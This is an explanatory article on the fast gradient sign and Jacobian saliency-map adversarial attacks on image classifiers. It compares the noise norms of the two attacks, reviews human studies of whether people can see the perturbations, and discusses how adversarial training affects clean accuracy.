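# Visible noise in fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks, and its effect on clean accuracy in training

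## How the two attacks work and what noise they leave

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model mislabels it, while its true label stays the same. The best-known examples are images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but calls it a gibbon after a small, calculated change to the pixels, even though a person still sees a panda. The paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a quick way to compute such changes, which alters almost every pixel slightly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) described another method, now usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only a few pixels but alters them a lot.

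The fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks both leave noise in the picture. Researchers disagree about whether people can see this noise and how to measure its visibility. Training a classifier on such pictures to make it resist attacks moves its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its predicted label changes, and researchers also disagree about whether the boundary moves far enough to reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Both disagreements depend on what the attacks do to individual pixels.

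### Pictures, losses and norms

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, holds greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a list x of 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The digits are white on a black background. Colour pictures have three values per pixel. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004.

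The classifier turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the label. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

Training relies on a loss J, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The gradient of J lists how fast J changes as each of its inputs changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image in a way that raises the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

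The perturbation η = x′ − x is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered picture and the original. Its size depends on how it is measured, and most papers use an Lp norm, (Σ|ηᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where ηᵢ are the entries of η. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest single change. By convention, L0 is the number of pixels that changed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built a separate attack for each of L0, L2 and L∞, but warned that none of the three perfectly matches human judgement of similarity.

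### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM follows from a straight-line approximation. Close to the original picture, the loss behaves roughly like

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". Suppose the attacker may move no pixel by more than ε and wants the loss as high as possible. Each pixel contributes its own term, ηᵢ times its gradient entry gᵢ, and no term affects any other. The best an attacker can get from pixel i is ε|gᵢ|, by moving it the full distance ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign. Doing that for every pixel at once gives

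η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

and the loss goes up by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The whole attack costs one gradient computation and one step. It also throws away the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel that hardly matters moves exactly as far as the pixel that matters most. Hence the all-over character of the noise.

For example, a model that labels four-pixel pictures might compute a score s = w·x with weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2), and assign label A when s is positive and B when it is negative. The picture x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) scores 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.5, so it gets the label A, which is correct. To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the score, so they move each pixel against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) and the altered picture is (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7). The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8,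 to −0.3, and the label changes to B. Noise of the same size chosen without this calculation changes the score far less. Adding 0.1 to all four pixels, for instance, would raise the score by 0.2 and leave the label as A.

The effect grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation moves the score by εmn, while no pixel changes by more than ε, however large n is. If the toy model had 784 pixels instead of four, with weights of the same average size, an ε of only about 0.0005 would lower the score by 0.8. That is an eighth of one brightness step in an 8-bit file. Their larger claim was that neural networks, although non-linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, because engineers favour components that are nearly linear and easy to train.

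For logistic regression, a linear model with two labels, the approximation is exact, so FGSM gives the most damaging perturbation that the cap on each pixel allows. In one such model, which distinguished 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are nonlinear, so FGSM only approximates the most damaging perturbation for them, but it was still effective in 2014. A maxout network, a strong multi-layer design of the time, mislabelled 89.4% of MNIST digits altered with ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of altered images at ε = 0.1 (on rescaled pixels).

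The visibility of FGSM noise depends heavily on ε, so a claim that the noise is invisible or obvious means little without a value for ε. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which on that network's input scale is the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. For the digits it was 0.25, about 64 such steps. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the larger value by arguing that an MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink".

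FGSM's designers built it for speed, as Carlini and Wagner stressed, and it does not search for the smallest perturbation that works. Carlini and Wagner tested a targeted form, which subtracts ε·sign of the gradient for a chosen wrong label instead of adding it for the right one, and searched for the smallest ε that produced that label. With random targets on MNIST, they found a working ε for 42% of images, with a mean of 0.26. An iterative version, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and keeps the total within the cap, succeeded for every image with a mean ε of 0.19. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey by Yuan, He and colleagues, lists other variants that keep the raw gradient instead of its sign, add momentum across steps, or take a random step first. All except the raw-gradient version keep the flat cap on each pixel.

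### The saliency map attack

Papernot and colleagues instead aimed to make the classifier output a wrong label chosen in advance, such as 7 for an image of a 0, while changing as few pixels as possible.

The attack begins with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one entry for each combination of pixel and class. Each entry is the rate at which that class's output changes as that pixel gets brighter. For an MNIST classifier the table has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries, while FGSM uses only 784 derivatives, one per pixel. Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives at the last layer before softmax, because softmax produces extreme values that make the table less informative. A later variant uses the softmax probabilities instead.

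The attack uses the Jacobian to compute a saliency score for each pixel. The score depends on α, the derivative of the target class with respect to that pixel, and β, the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes. If increasing the pixel raises the target class (α > 0) and lowers the other classes taken together (β < 0), the score is α × |β|. Otherwise, the score is zero.

Very few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack scores pairs, adding the two pixels' values of α and of β before it applies the conditions. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 but fails because its other-class sum is 0.1, slightly above zero. A second pixel has an other-class sum of −6 but fails because its target derivative is −0.5. Together they have α = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and β = 0.1 − 6 = −5.9. The pair passes both tests, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55, because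 each pixel's large value outweighs the other's small value of the wrong sign.

The attack takes the pair with the highest score and changes both pixels by an amount θ, which was +1 in the main experiments. Brightness cannot exceed 1, so adding 1 turns any pixel fully white, and the pixel is then removed from the search. After each change the attack recomputes the Jacobian on the altered picture and picks the next pair. It never undoes an earlier change. The loop ends when the classifier gives the target label, when no pixels remain, or when the share of changed pixels reaches a set maximum. Papernot and colleagues called this share the distortion and wrote it as ε, a letter that FGSM uses for a different quantity, the change to each pixel. With the maximum at 14.5%, the attack can run for up to 56 rounds and whiten 112 pixels.

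The saliency-map attack was tested on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, with 10,000 images from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets. Each image was attacked nine times, once for each wrong label, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts reached the chosen label. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. In one grid of 90 altered digits, the distortion ranged from 0.26%, a single pair of pixels, to 13.78%, or 108 pixels. It was hard to turn other digits into a 1 or a 7 and easy to turn them into a 0, 8 or 9, plausibly because this version of the attack could only add ink. A version that removed ink (θ = −1) reached the target in only 64.7% of attempts.

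JSMA's search over pairs becomes impractical on large images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs to search per round, which is manageable. Carlini and Wagner calculated that for ImageNet photographs, at 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, every round would take about 2³⁶ operations. They could not run the attack on these images, and when they searched single pixels instead, its success rate fell sharply. Almost everything known about JSMA's noise therefore comes from small images.

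Later researchers changed the scoring. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, proposed a Non-Targeted JSMA, which lowers the true class's score and accepts any wrong label, and a Maximal JSMA, which in every round considers all classes and both directions of change and picks the best pair of pixels. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, pointed out that the original score counts every class's derivative equally, even when a class already has a very low probability. If the classifier gives probability 0.5 to one class, 0.49 to the target and 0.01 to a third, nearly all the benefit comes from lowering the first. Their Weighted JSMA therefore multiplies each derivative by that class's current probability. Their Taylor JSMA also favours pixels with more room left to brighten. Both needed to change fewer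 pixels than the original attack.

### Measuring the noise on one digit

The figures below compare the two attacks on an MNIST digit, using FGSM at ε = 0.25, the value from the 2014 experiments, and JSMA with 32 pixels changed, the average from the 2015 experiments. The FGSM figures assume that every pixel moves by the full ε. The JSMA figures are upper limits, because a pixel that was already partly white moves by less than 1.

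| Norm | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | JSMA, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 784 | 32 |
| L1 (sum of changes) | 196 | up to 32 |
| L2 (Euclidean length) | 7 | up to 5.7 |
| L∞ (largest change) | 0.25 | up to 1 |

JSMA's noise is up to four times as large as FGSM's when measured by L∞, but at most a sixth as large when measured by L1. If a paper reports only one of these norms, that choice determines which attack appears to add more noise.

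The order in the L2 row can reverse. Brightness must stay between 0 and 1, and most of an MNIST picture is black background. Where FGSM tries to darken a pixel that is already black, clipping cancels the change. If clipping cancels more than 272 of the 784 changes, FGSM's L2 size falls below JSMA's upper limit of 5.7. Even without clipping, FGSM's L2 size is below that limit when ε is less than about 0.2, and its noise is smaller by L1 as well when ε is less than about 0.04.

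Within one attack, the number of changed pixels can also rise while the L2 size falls. Wiyatno and Xu ran Maximal JSMA on MNIST with full-size changes and found a mean of 14.9 changed pixels and an L2 size of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a cap of 0.5 on any pixel, the number of changed pixels rose to 31.5 and the L2 size fell to 1.71. They looked at the digits, without running a test with observers, and remarked that changes below full size left the pictures closer to the originals. The figure of 32 pixels also varies between experiments. Carlini and Wagner ran JSMA on their own MNIST network with random target labels and needed 56 on average, while their own L0 attack needed 16.

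FGSM raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount, which adds a texture to the whole picture. On a photograph at a very small ε, this looks like faint grain. On a black MNIST background at ε = 0.25, the raised pixels show up as grey mottling, and the strokes of the digit lose some brightness in places. JSMA, by contrast, leaves most of the picture untouched and scatters isolated white specks across the rest. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for their altered digits than for clean ones, as one would expect when fully white dots land on black.

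JSMA's specks sometimes form a recognisable shape. When Papernot and colleagues started the attack from a black picture, the pixels it filled in for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked like those digits. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that FGSM's pattern for the model that told 3s from 7s had no visible connection with either digit. The resemblance does not seem to be essential to sparse attacks, since Carlini and Wagner repeated the black-picture test with their own method, which changes fewer pixels, and could not recognise any of the results.

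### What "visible" can mean

People who argue about whether this noise is visible often confuse questions that have different answers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separated these questions by asking what an attacker needs.

Sometimes the attacker only needs the content to survive. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can openly crop and distort the video to get it past an automatic copyright filter, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and want only to follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues called such a change content-preserving. For a digit or a photograph, the matching test is recognisability, or whether people still give the altered picture its original label.

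A much stricter requirement is that nobody can tell the altered picture from the original. Gilmer and colleagues called this "indistinguishable" because the word implies a comparison with the original. They looked for a real system where an attacker would strictly need this and found no compelling case, although an attacker would often benefit from coming close. Whether viewers can tell the two pictures apart also depends on how long they have to look and whether they have any reason to look for differences.

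In between, the attacker may need the altered picture to raise no suspicion when someone sees it alone. Guards who watch a camera-controlled entrance have no "before" picture of each visitor's face, so a disguise only has to look like a real face. Gilmer and colleagues called this a non-suspicious input. Detectability, meaning whether people can tell that someone has altered the picture, needs different experiments for pictures seen alone and pictures compared with the original. A digit with thirty white specks might pass as a bad scan to a viewer who has never seen the clean version, but a viewer who saw the two side by side would spot the change at once.

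The original papers blur these distinctions. Papernot and colleagues wrote that their perturbations "must remain indistinguishable to humans", but they tested recognisability by asking people which digit they saw. Readers who see the word "imperceptible" in this literature have to check which of these properties the researchers measured, if any.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples that keep their original, correct labels and are generated against the current version of the model. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. They minimised αJ(x) + (1 − α)J(x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ)) instead of the ordinary loss J(x), with α = 0.5 so that each clean picture and its altered version counted equally. The trainer keeps regenerating the examples because the weights change throughout training, and a perturbation computed against old weights follows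 a gradient that the model no longer has. The labels stay the same, so an altered 3 is still labelled 3. That label is correct only if the noise leaves the 3 readable, and nobody checks each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues described the labeller as a heuristic that copies the label from a nearby point.

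## The case that the noise does not matter to people

The claim that people cannot see adversarial noise is older than both attacks. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that small, calculated changes could make an image classifier mislabel pictures it had labelled correctly. Papernot and colleagues later described one of their examples, a vehicle that the network labelled an ostrich. A year after the 2013 work, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, summarized it and wrote that in some image collections, such as ImageNet, the altered pictures were indistinguishable to the human eye from the originals.

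That result does not necessarily hold for FGSM or JSMA. Szegedy's group used a slow optimisation method that searches for a small change that fools the model, whereas FGSM takes one step of a preset size and JSMA turns pixels fully white. The summary also covers only "some datasets".

Goodfellow and colleagues thought invisible noise mattered even without an attacker. Computer vision researchers often used the distance between a network's internal features as a measure of how different two pictures look to people. That measure is flawed if a network can assign two pictures that look the same to entirely different classes.

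The claim that the noise does not matter to people is still common. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with altered and original pictures that seem identical to the human eye, then restates this "mathematically" as a small norm of the difference between them. This replaces a claim about human perception with a numerical one. For years, researchers did little to test the claim about perception. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes the accepted view as being that noise which fools many models has no effect on human perception, and notes that nobody had investigated this thoroughly. The paper reports an effect on people who get only a brief look, so the view is most defensible for people who have longer to look.

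### Changes too small for the file to record

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave an argument based on the precision of cameras and image files, which does not depend on human eyesight. An 8-bit file discards any difference finer than one brightness step. If two pictures differ at every pixel by less than the camera or the file can record, the difference carries no usable information about the scene, and there is no good reason for a classifier to label them differently. So where the classes are well separated, they argued, an image x and its altered copy x + η should get the same label as long as the L∞ norm of η is below ε, with ε small enough for the sensor or the file to discard.

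Extremely faint noise cannot be seen in a saved picture, because saving rounds every pixel value to the nearest step and erases any change of less than half a step. The rounding also removes the attack, so an attacker could fool the 784-pixel toy model with noise this faint only by feeding unrounded numbers straight into it.

The panda's noise changes pixel values by one full step, about the smallest change that a saved file can keep. Strictly, it falls just outside the condition, which covers only changes that the file would discard. The argument still mostly applies, because rounding alone can put two almost equal light levels one step apart. The panda's caption describes the noise as "imperceptibly small", without a test on observers. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, criticized the field's preoccupation with small noise but agreed that people cannot distinguish pictures with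 sufficiently small Lp perturbations from the originals.

A network can react strongly to noise that people ignore. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this effect to steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary pictures. A linear model responds to whatever lines up best with its weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger. A person does not share those weights, so there is no reason to expect the pattern to look like more than grain to them.

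### Larger steps and a weaker claim

The panda is a single picture, and FGSM's headline error rates came from much larger steps. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits, more than the maxout network did. That step is far larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit file can store, so the argument from file precision no longer applies.

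For digits, Goodfellow and colleagues relied instead on the ink-or-no-ink argument, and expected a classifier to cope with changes "within a range of width 0.5", or 0.25 in either direction. With ε = 0.25, a black pixel can rise no higher than 0.25 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.75, so a rule that counts everything above 0.5 as ink would recover a purely black-and-white digit exactly. Only grey pixels at the edges of strokes, with starting values between 0.25 and 0.75, could cross that threshold.

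They added that people can read such digits "without difficulty". This is very plausible, since the strokes stay much brighter than the background. But it is a much weaker claim than the one about the panda, because a digit can look plainly mottled and still be readable as a 3. They made the remark in a footnote without an experiment to support it, though later researchers did show both attacks' noise to human subjects.

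The figure for CIFAR-10 has even less support. The ε of 0.1 applied to preprocessed pictures whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so each value moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The ink argument does not help here, because colour photographs do not encode their content in just two levels. Goodfellow and colleagues described the preprocessing of these pictures but, unlike with the digits, did not comment on how well people could read them.

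### The Mechanical Turk study of saliency-map digits

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and showed them MNIST digits in sets of three. They asked whether each picture showed a digit and, if so, which one.

| Pictures | Participants | Pictures shown | Called a digit | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 222 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
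| θ = +1, distortion below 14.29% | 184, with the row below | 1,707, with the row below | 95% | 90% |
| θ = +1, distortion above 14.29% | as above | as above | – | 71% |
| Various θ | 203 | 5,355 | 96% | 95% |

The last row comes from an experiment that varied θ, the change to each chosen pixel. When θ was between −0.7 and +0.7, participants read the altered digits about as well as unaltered ones. They did slightly worse at the largest changes, with 90.5% correct at θ = −1 and 90% at θ = +1. However, smaller changes forced the attack to alter more pixels, which is why Papernot and colleagues chose +1 for their main experiments.

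The three groups add up to 461 people, not 349, and Papernot and colleagues did not explain the difference. Some workers may have come back for more tasks and joined more than one experiment. In one experiment 184 people judged 1,707 pictures, and in another 203 people judged 5,355. Both picture totals divide exactly by three, which fits workers taking several three-picture tasks each, on average about three in the first experiment and nine in the second. If so, the answers came from fewer independent readers than one would assume from the totals, and the percentages are less precise than they look.

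The 14.29% threshold equals 112 pixels, the most that the attack could whiten in the main experiments. The 71% figure covers all distortions above that limit, however large. The study therefore shows that digits within the limit stay mostly readable, but not how much distortion it takes before people start to misread them. That is enough to judge the attack as Papernot and colleagues ran it, because successful attempts used less than a third of the allowed pixels on average.

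The best evidence for this view comes from comparing people with the network. The network classified 99.41% of the MNIST test set correctly, while participants classified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. The attack made the network output a chosen wrong label nearly every time, but it lowered people's accuracy by only about five percentage points, so any noise they noticed rarely changed which digit they saw.

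An increase of five points still matters if the estimate is right, because misreadings roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 10%. But the baseline is uncertain. With 222 answers, its margin of error is about three percentage points even if every answer is independent. Papernot and colleagues called the experiments preliminary and described no checks for inattentive participants. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) complained in *SCOOTER* that human studies of adversarial pictures typically leave out such safeguards and don't calculate how many participants they need.

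### Reading a digit and noticing the noise

Papernot and colleagues concluded from these results that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but the results show only that people still classify digits correctly below 14.29% distortion. Someone can read a 7 surrounded by thirty white specks and still see the specks. Nobody asked the participants whether a picture looked altered. The closest question was whether it showed a digit, and the right answer for a speckled 7 is "yes" whether or not the participant noticed the specks.

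Looking at their own pictures, Papernot and colleagues thought that noise from removing ink seemed harder to see than noise from adding it. Yet participants read full-strength versions of both almost equally well, at 90.5% and 90%. If that impression was right, the reading scores did not reflect a difference in how noticeable the noise was.

Fazlija and colleagues designed a study around the missing question, "Is this image real or modified?" Each participant rates 50 genuine photographs and 50 altered ones on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". The software assigns the pictures at random, so a participant may not see both versions of the same photograph. Six further items identify participants who are not paying attention. Their experiments used attacks that recolour pictures or rework them with image generators, so the ratings don't directly measure how real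 FGSM or JSMA images look. But asking the same question about digits with 32 white specks would have tested Papernot and colleagues' claim.

Their data do support a more modest claim from their discussion of the results, that the great majority of the altered digits "retain human recognizability". Once the noise is larger than a step or two, the view that it does not matter to people is defensible only in a similar form, that people may well see the noise but it does not change what they take the picture to show.

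### When readability is enough for an attacker

How much an attacker gains from this depends on who looks at the picture and what that person wants. Papernot and colleagues had spam in mind as one case. A spammer who sends an advertisement as an image needs the recipient to be able to read it, and a few specks hardly matter. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that real spammers build such images from scratch, so nobody has a clean original to compare. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person needs the victim to stay recognisable and the automatic filter to fail, so obvious noise would not defeat the purpose.

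Papernot and colleagues also mentioned stop signs altered so that a driverless car fails to stop. A visible change can work here too, and Gilmer and colleagues noted that the attacker could use stickers or scratches, or simply knock the sign over. Sometimes no person checks the input. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone only has to fool the phone's software, so the input need not resemble anything to a human.

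When a person is checking for tampering, an altered digit has to do more than stay readable. Suppose a machine reads handwritten amounts on payment forms and a clerk glances over them. A JSMA-altered 1 that the machine reads as a 9 still looks like a 1 to the clerk, so the clerk has no reason to question the amount. But if the clerk also pulls out forms that look odd, thirty white specks on a dark background could be enough to stop the payment. If the clerk has a clean copy for comparison, much fainter noise could reveal the attack. The Mechanical Turk study measured whether people would read the right digit, but did not estimate how often a clerk would pull out the form.

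Attackers who could succeed with visible noise may still prefer less of it. Gilmer and colleagues mentioned that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may keep working for longer before anyone discovers it.

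## The case that people see the noise

Papernot and colleagues asked people to read altered digits but not to compare them with the originals. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues asked for both and tested FGSM as well as JSMA. They recruited 300 people through Mechanical Turk for each attack and gave each person 210 trials, split equally among three tasks, with no time limit. Participants identified the digit in a single picture, decided whether two pictures showed the same digit, and rated how similar two pictures were from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("identical").

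| Correct answers | JSMA experiment | FGSM experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an unaltered digit | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Reading an altered digit | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Matching an altered digit to its original | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Telling an altered digit from a clean digit of the wrong class | 99.7% | 94.8% |

People misread 17.3% of the digits altered with FGSM, nearly eight times their error rate on clean ones. With JSMA, the error rate rose only from 3.2% on clean digits to 5.8% on altered ones. FGSM's noise also caused more mistakes when people compared two digits, though fewer than when they read a single digit.

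### Similarity ratings for JSMA digits

These scores concern recognisability. The similarity ratings are better evidence of whether people noticed the noise.

For JSMA, ratings fell as the noise grew, by about 0.021 points for each extra unit of L1 distance, which is equivalent to turning one more black pixel fully white. That adds up to about 1.8 points on the ten-point scale between the least altered digit in the test, at a distance of 14, and the most altered, at 100. Over the same range, distance had no significant effect on how well people read or matched the digits, so participants were responding to differences that did not interfere with reading.

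Harding and colleagues concluded that people notice the changes and that earlier claims of human insensitivity were overstated. Their study is the most direct evidence against Papernot and colleagues' statement that people cannot perceive JSMA's noise. But participants had the original in front of them, so we cannot tell from the ratings how many would have suspected a speckled digit seen alone.

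Some participants may also have rated how alike the digits were, rather than how alike the pictures looked. This could explain why participants who gave these JSMA pairs higher similarity ratings tended to read digits slightly better (r = 0.15). Harding and colleagues suggested the opposite relationship, that people who rate altered digits as very unlike the originals may be less likely to misread them.

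### Why the digits do not give a fair comparison of the attacks

FGSM added much more noise than JSMA, so the gap between 94.2% and 82.7% does not show that FGSM's noise is worse for people than the same amount of JSMA's. Harding and colleagues deliberately chose the most altered pictures available for each comparison. The mean L1 distance was 296.1 for FGSM and 54 for JSMA. The difference in L2 distance is smaller, at about 10.6 for the average FGSM digit and at most 7.4 for the average JSMA digit.

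FGSM's distances ranged from 78.4 to 313.6. Dividing by 784 pixels gives ε values of exactly 0.1 to 0.4, with a mean of about 0.38. The round endpoints suggest that Harding and colleagues measured the noise before clipping, so participants probably saw somewhat less of it.

Even so, a step of 0.4 can leave only a fifth of the original contrast between background and stroke, because a black pixel can rise to 0.4 while a white one falls to 0.6. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that people can easily read digits at ε = 0.25, where at least half of the contrast remains. Most of the FGSM digits in this experiment had much more noise than that, so the 82.7% result does not refute their claim. Matching the two attacks on L1 would have required an FGSM step of only about 0.07.

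Harding and colleagues offered two explanations for the lower score: there was more noise, and it was spread over the whole picture. Their data cannot separate these two effects, because the FGSM distances were too close together to show whether people made more mistakes as the noise grew.

The JSMA digits were also noisier than usual. An L1 distance of 54 requires changing at least 54 pixels, or about 7% of the picture, while Papernot and colleagues' successful attacks needed to change only 4.02% on average. People still read 94.2% of the noisier digits correctly, which supports the view that JSMA's noise rarely hides the digit.

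Harding and colleagues said this result was consistent with Papernot's earlier Mechanical Turk study, but they reported its scores for unaltered digits as its scores for altered ones. Harding's participants read altered digits better than Papernot's did within the distortion limit (94.2% against 90%), even though the digits were more heavily altered than average. Harding and colleagues paid bonuses for good performance, which may have helped.

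### How much noise people notice in photographs

Added ink shows up unusually well on a plain black background, so these results may not apply to photographs. Other researchers have looked for the smallest ε at which people notice noise in colour pictures. None of the studies below used JSMA, so they can only help to judge noise that covers much or all of a picture, as FGSM's does.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people alongside their tests of a new training method. Participants viewed bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, one at a time, and said whether each was altered. The noise came from attacks on one of two standard networks, but Redgrave and Czajka do not name the attack used for the survey. Each participant judged 50 pictures, which were ten photographs in five versions: clean,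 and with ε at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the noise at 1/255, but they spotted it more than half of the time at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

Guessing cannot account for most of the 80%. Four fifths of these pictures were altered, which could encourage people to answer "altered" whenever they were unsure. But they would then have given that answer for pictures with noise at 1/255 too, and they rarely did.

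Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, studied noise that people could add to their own photographs to stop an image generator from learning their faces. They made the noise with an iterative gradient-sign attack against the generator. They then showed 26 volunteers high-resolution photographs of faces, each beside its altered copy, and asked which was altered or whether both were the same. Volunteers picked the altered picture in 35% of trials at a noise level of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

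Xu and colleagues took the 35% as proof that people cannot see noise at 4/255, because random guessing among three options gives about 33%. That comparison is doubtful because every pair contained an altered picture, so "both the same" was always wrong, even though an honest person who saw no difference would have chosen it. A group that saw no noise and said so would have scored close to zero. The 35% could mean that the volunteers saw the noise in up to a third of the pairs, or that they saw very little and often guessed. To tell which, we would need to know how often they chose "both the same".

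Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, attacked networks that locate people's joints in photographs. They showed 36 people 31 pairs of pictures, with the original on the left. The paper does not name the attack used to make these pictures. Participants rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if the difference did not annoy them and 3 if it did.

From these ratings, Shah and colleagues calculated that the noise had a 17% chance of being perceptible at 4/255, 48% at 8/255 and 78% at 16/255. The figure for 4/255 is certainly too low. The average rating there was 1.44, and even if everyone who saw a difference had rated it 3, at least 22% of the ratings must have come from people who saw one. Shah and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the ratings, and the error seems to arise because, judging by their numbers, they counted only the part above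 2, although a rating of 2 already means the participant saw a difference. The averages and the spread of the curves imply that people saw a difference about 39% of the time at 4/255, 66% at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255.

| Photographs | Original beside the altered picture | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 330 people | no | over 50% | over 80% | – |
| Faces, 26 people | yes | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
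| Poses, 36 people (recalculated) | yes | about 39% | about 66% | about 88% |

The results for faces and poses are nearly the same once the rating error is removed. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the pose study had only about five pairs for each of its six noise levels. Still, in both studies, 4/255 is near the lower end of what people notice, and most people see noise at 16/255.

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, put the threshold for FGSM much higher, at about 15/255 for ImageNet photographs of 224 or 227 pixels a side. They judged this by looking through a few hundred altered pictures themselves, without recruiting participants, and called the number a rough estimate that depends heavily on the picture and the network. They seem to have been looking for the point at which the noise becomes slightly visible in almost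 every picture, whereas a threshold of 4/255 marks the point at which people start to notice it about half of the time. If so, 15/255 agrees well with the 88% that the other studies imply at 16/255.

### Why people did best without the original

Surprisingly, people found noise more often in the birds, which they saw without the original alongside, than in the faces. The instructions probably explain part of this. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants clean photographs next to altered ones at 8/255 and 1/255, so participants knew what kind of grain to look for. Each bird also appeared five times, so participants could compare versions from memory.

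The answer options differed too. In the face study, someone with a faint suspicion could choose "both the same", which counted as a miss. In the bird survey, people could choose only "altered" or "unaltered", and most pictures were altered.

Image resolution may also affect how visible the noise is. When a low-resolution photograph fills the same area of a screen as a high-resolution one, its pixels are larger and the noise is coarser. The bird pictures were only 224 pixels across, but participants used their own screens, so it is uncertain how large the noise appeared to them.

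These rates probably overstate how often people would notice an attack in practice, because survey participants were told that some pictures had been altered and were asked to look for the changes.

The thresholds may be slightly too high for FGSM. An iterative attack like the one used on the faces may move many pixels by less than ε, so FGSM's noise at the same ε is usually at least as large by L1 and L2. This suggests that FGSM noise is about as visible, but its pattern also differs, so the comparison doesn't replace a measurement.

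The original FGSM experiments on MNIST used a step of 0.25, four times the level at which nearly nine in ten answers in the face and pose studies reported a difference. MNIST backgrounds also have no detail to hide the noise, so probably few people would miss it.

### Whether an attack needs noise that people can see

An attacker can sometimes succeed with noise below 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary ResNet50, a widely used image network, labelled 73.72% of clean bird photographs correctly. A strong combination of attacks cut this to 0.15% with noise at 1/255, which people almost always missed. Even if people can see noise at 8/255, that does not protect an ordinary network that fails at 1/255.

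Fooling a network takes more noise when it has been trained against attacks. After standard adversarial training, the same type of network labelled only 34.63% of clean pictures correctly, but it still managed 27.79% at ε = 1/255, and its accuracy did not fall below 5% until ε reached 8/255. To make it fail almost every time, an attacker would have needed noise that most people in the survey could spot.

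Access to the network also affects how visible the noise must be. Luo and colleagues tested three leading networks of 2015 and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. With noise that was at most slightly visible, their attacks cut accuracy to between 10% and 20%. When they computed the noise on one network and used it against another, accuracy stayed between 40% and 60% even in the worst case. An attacker without access to the target network would therefore have needed more visible noise to do the same damage. The exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

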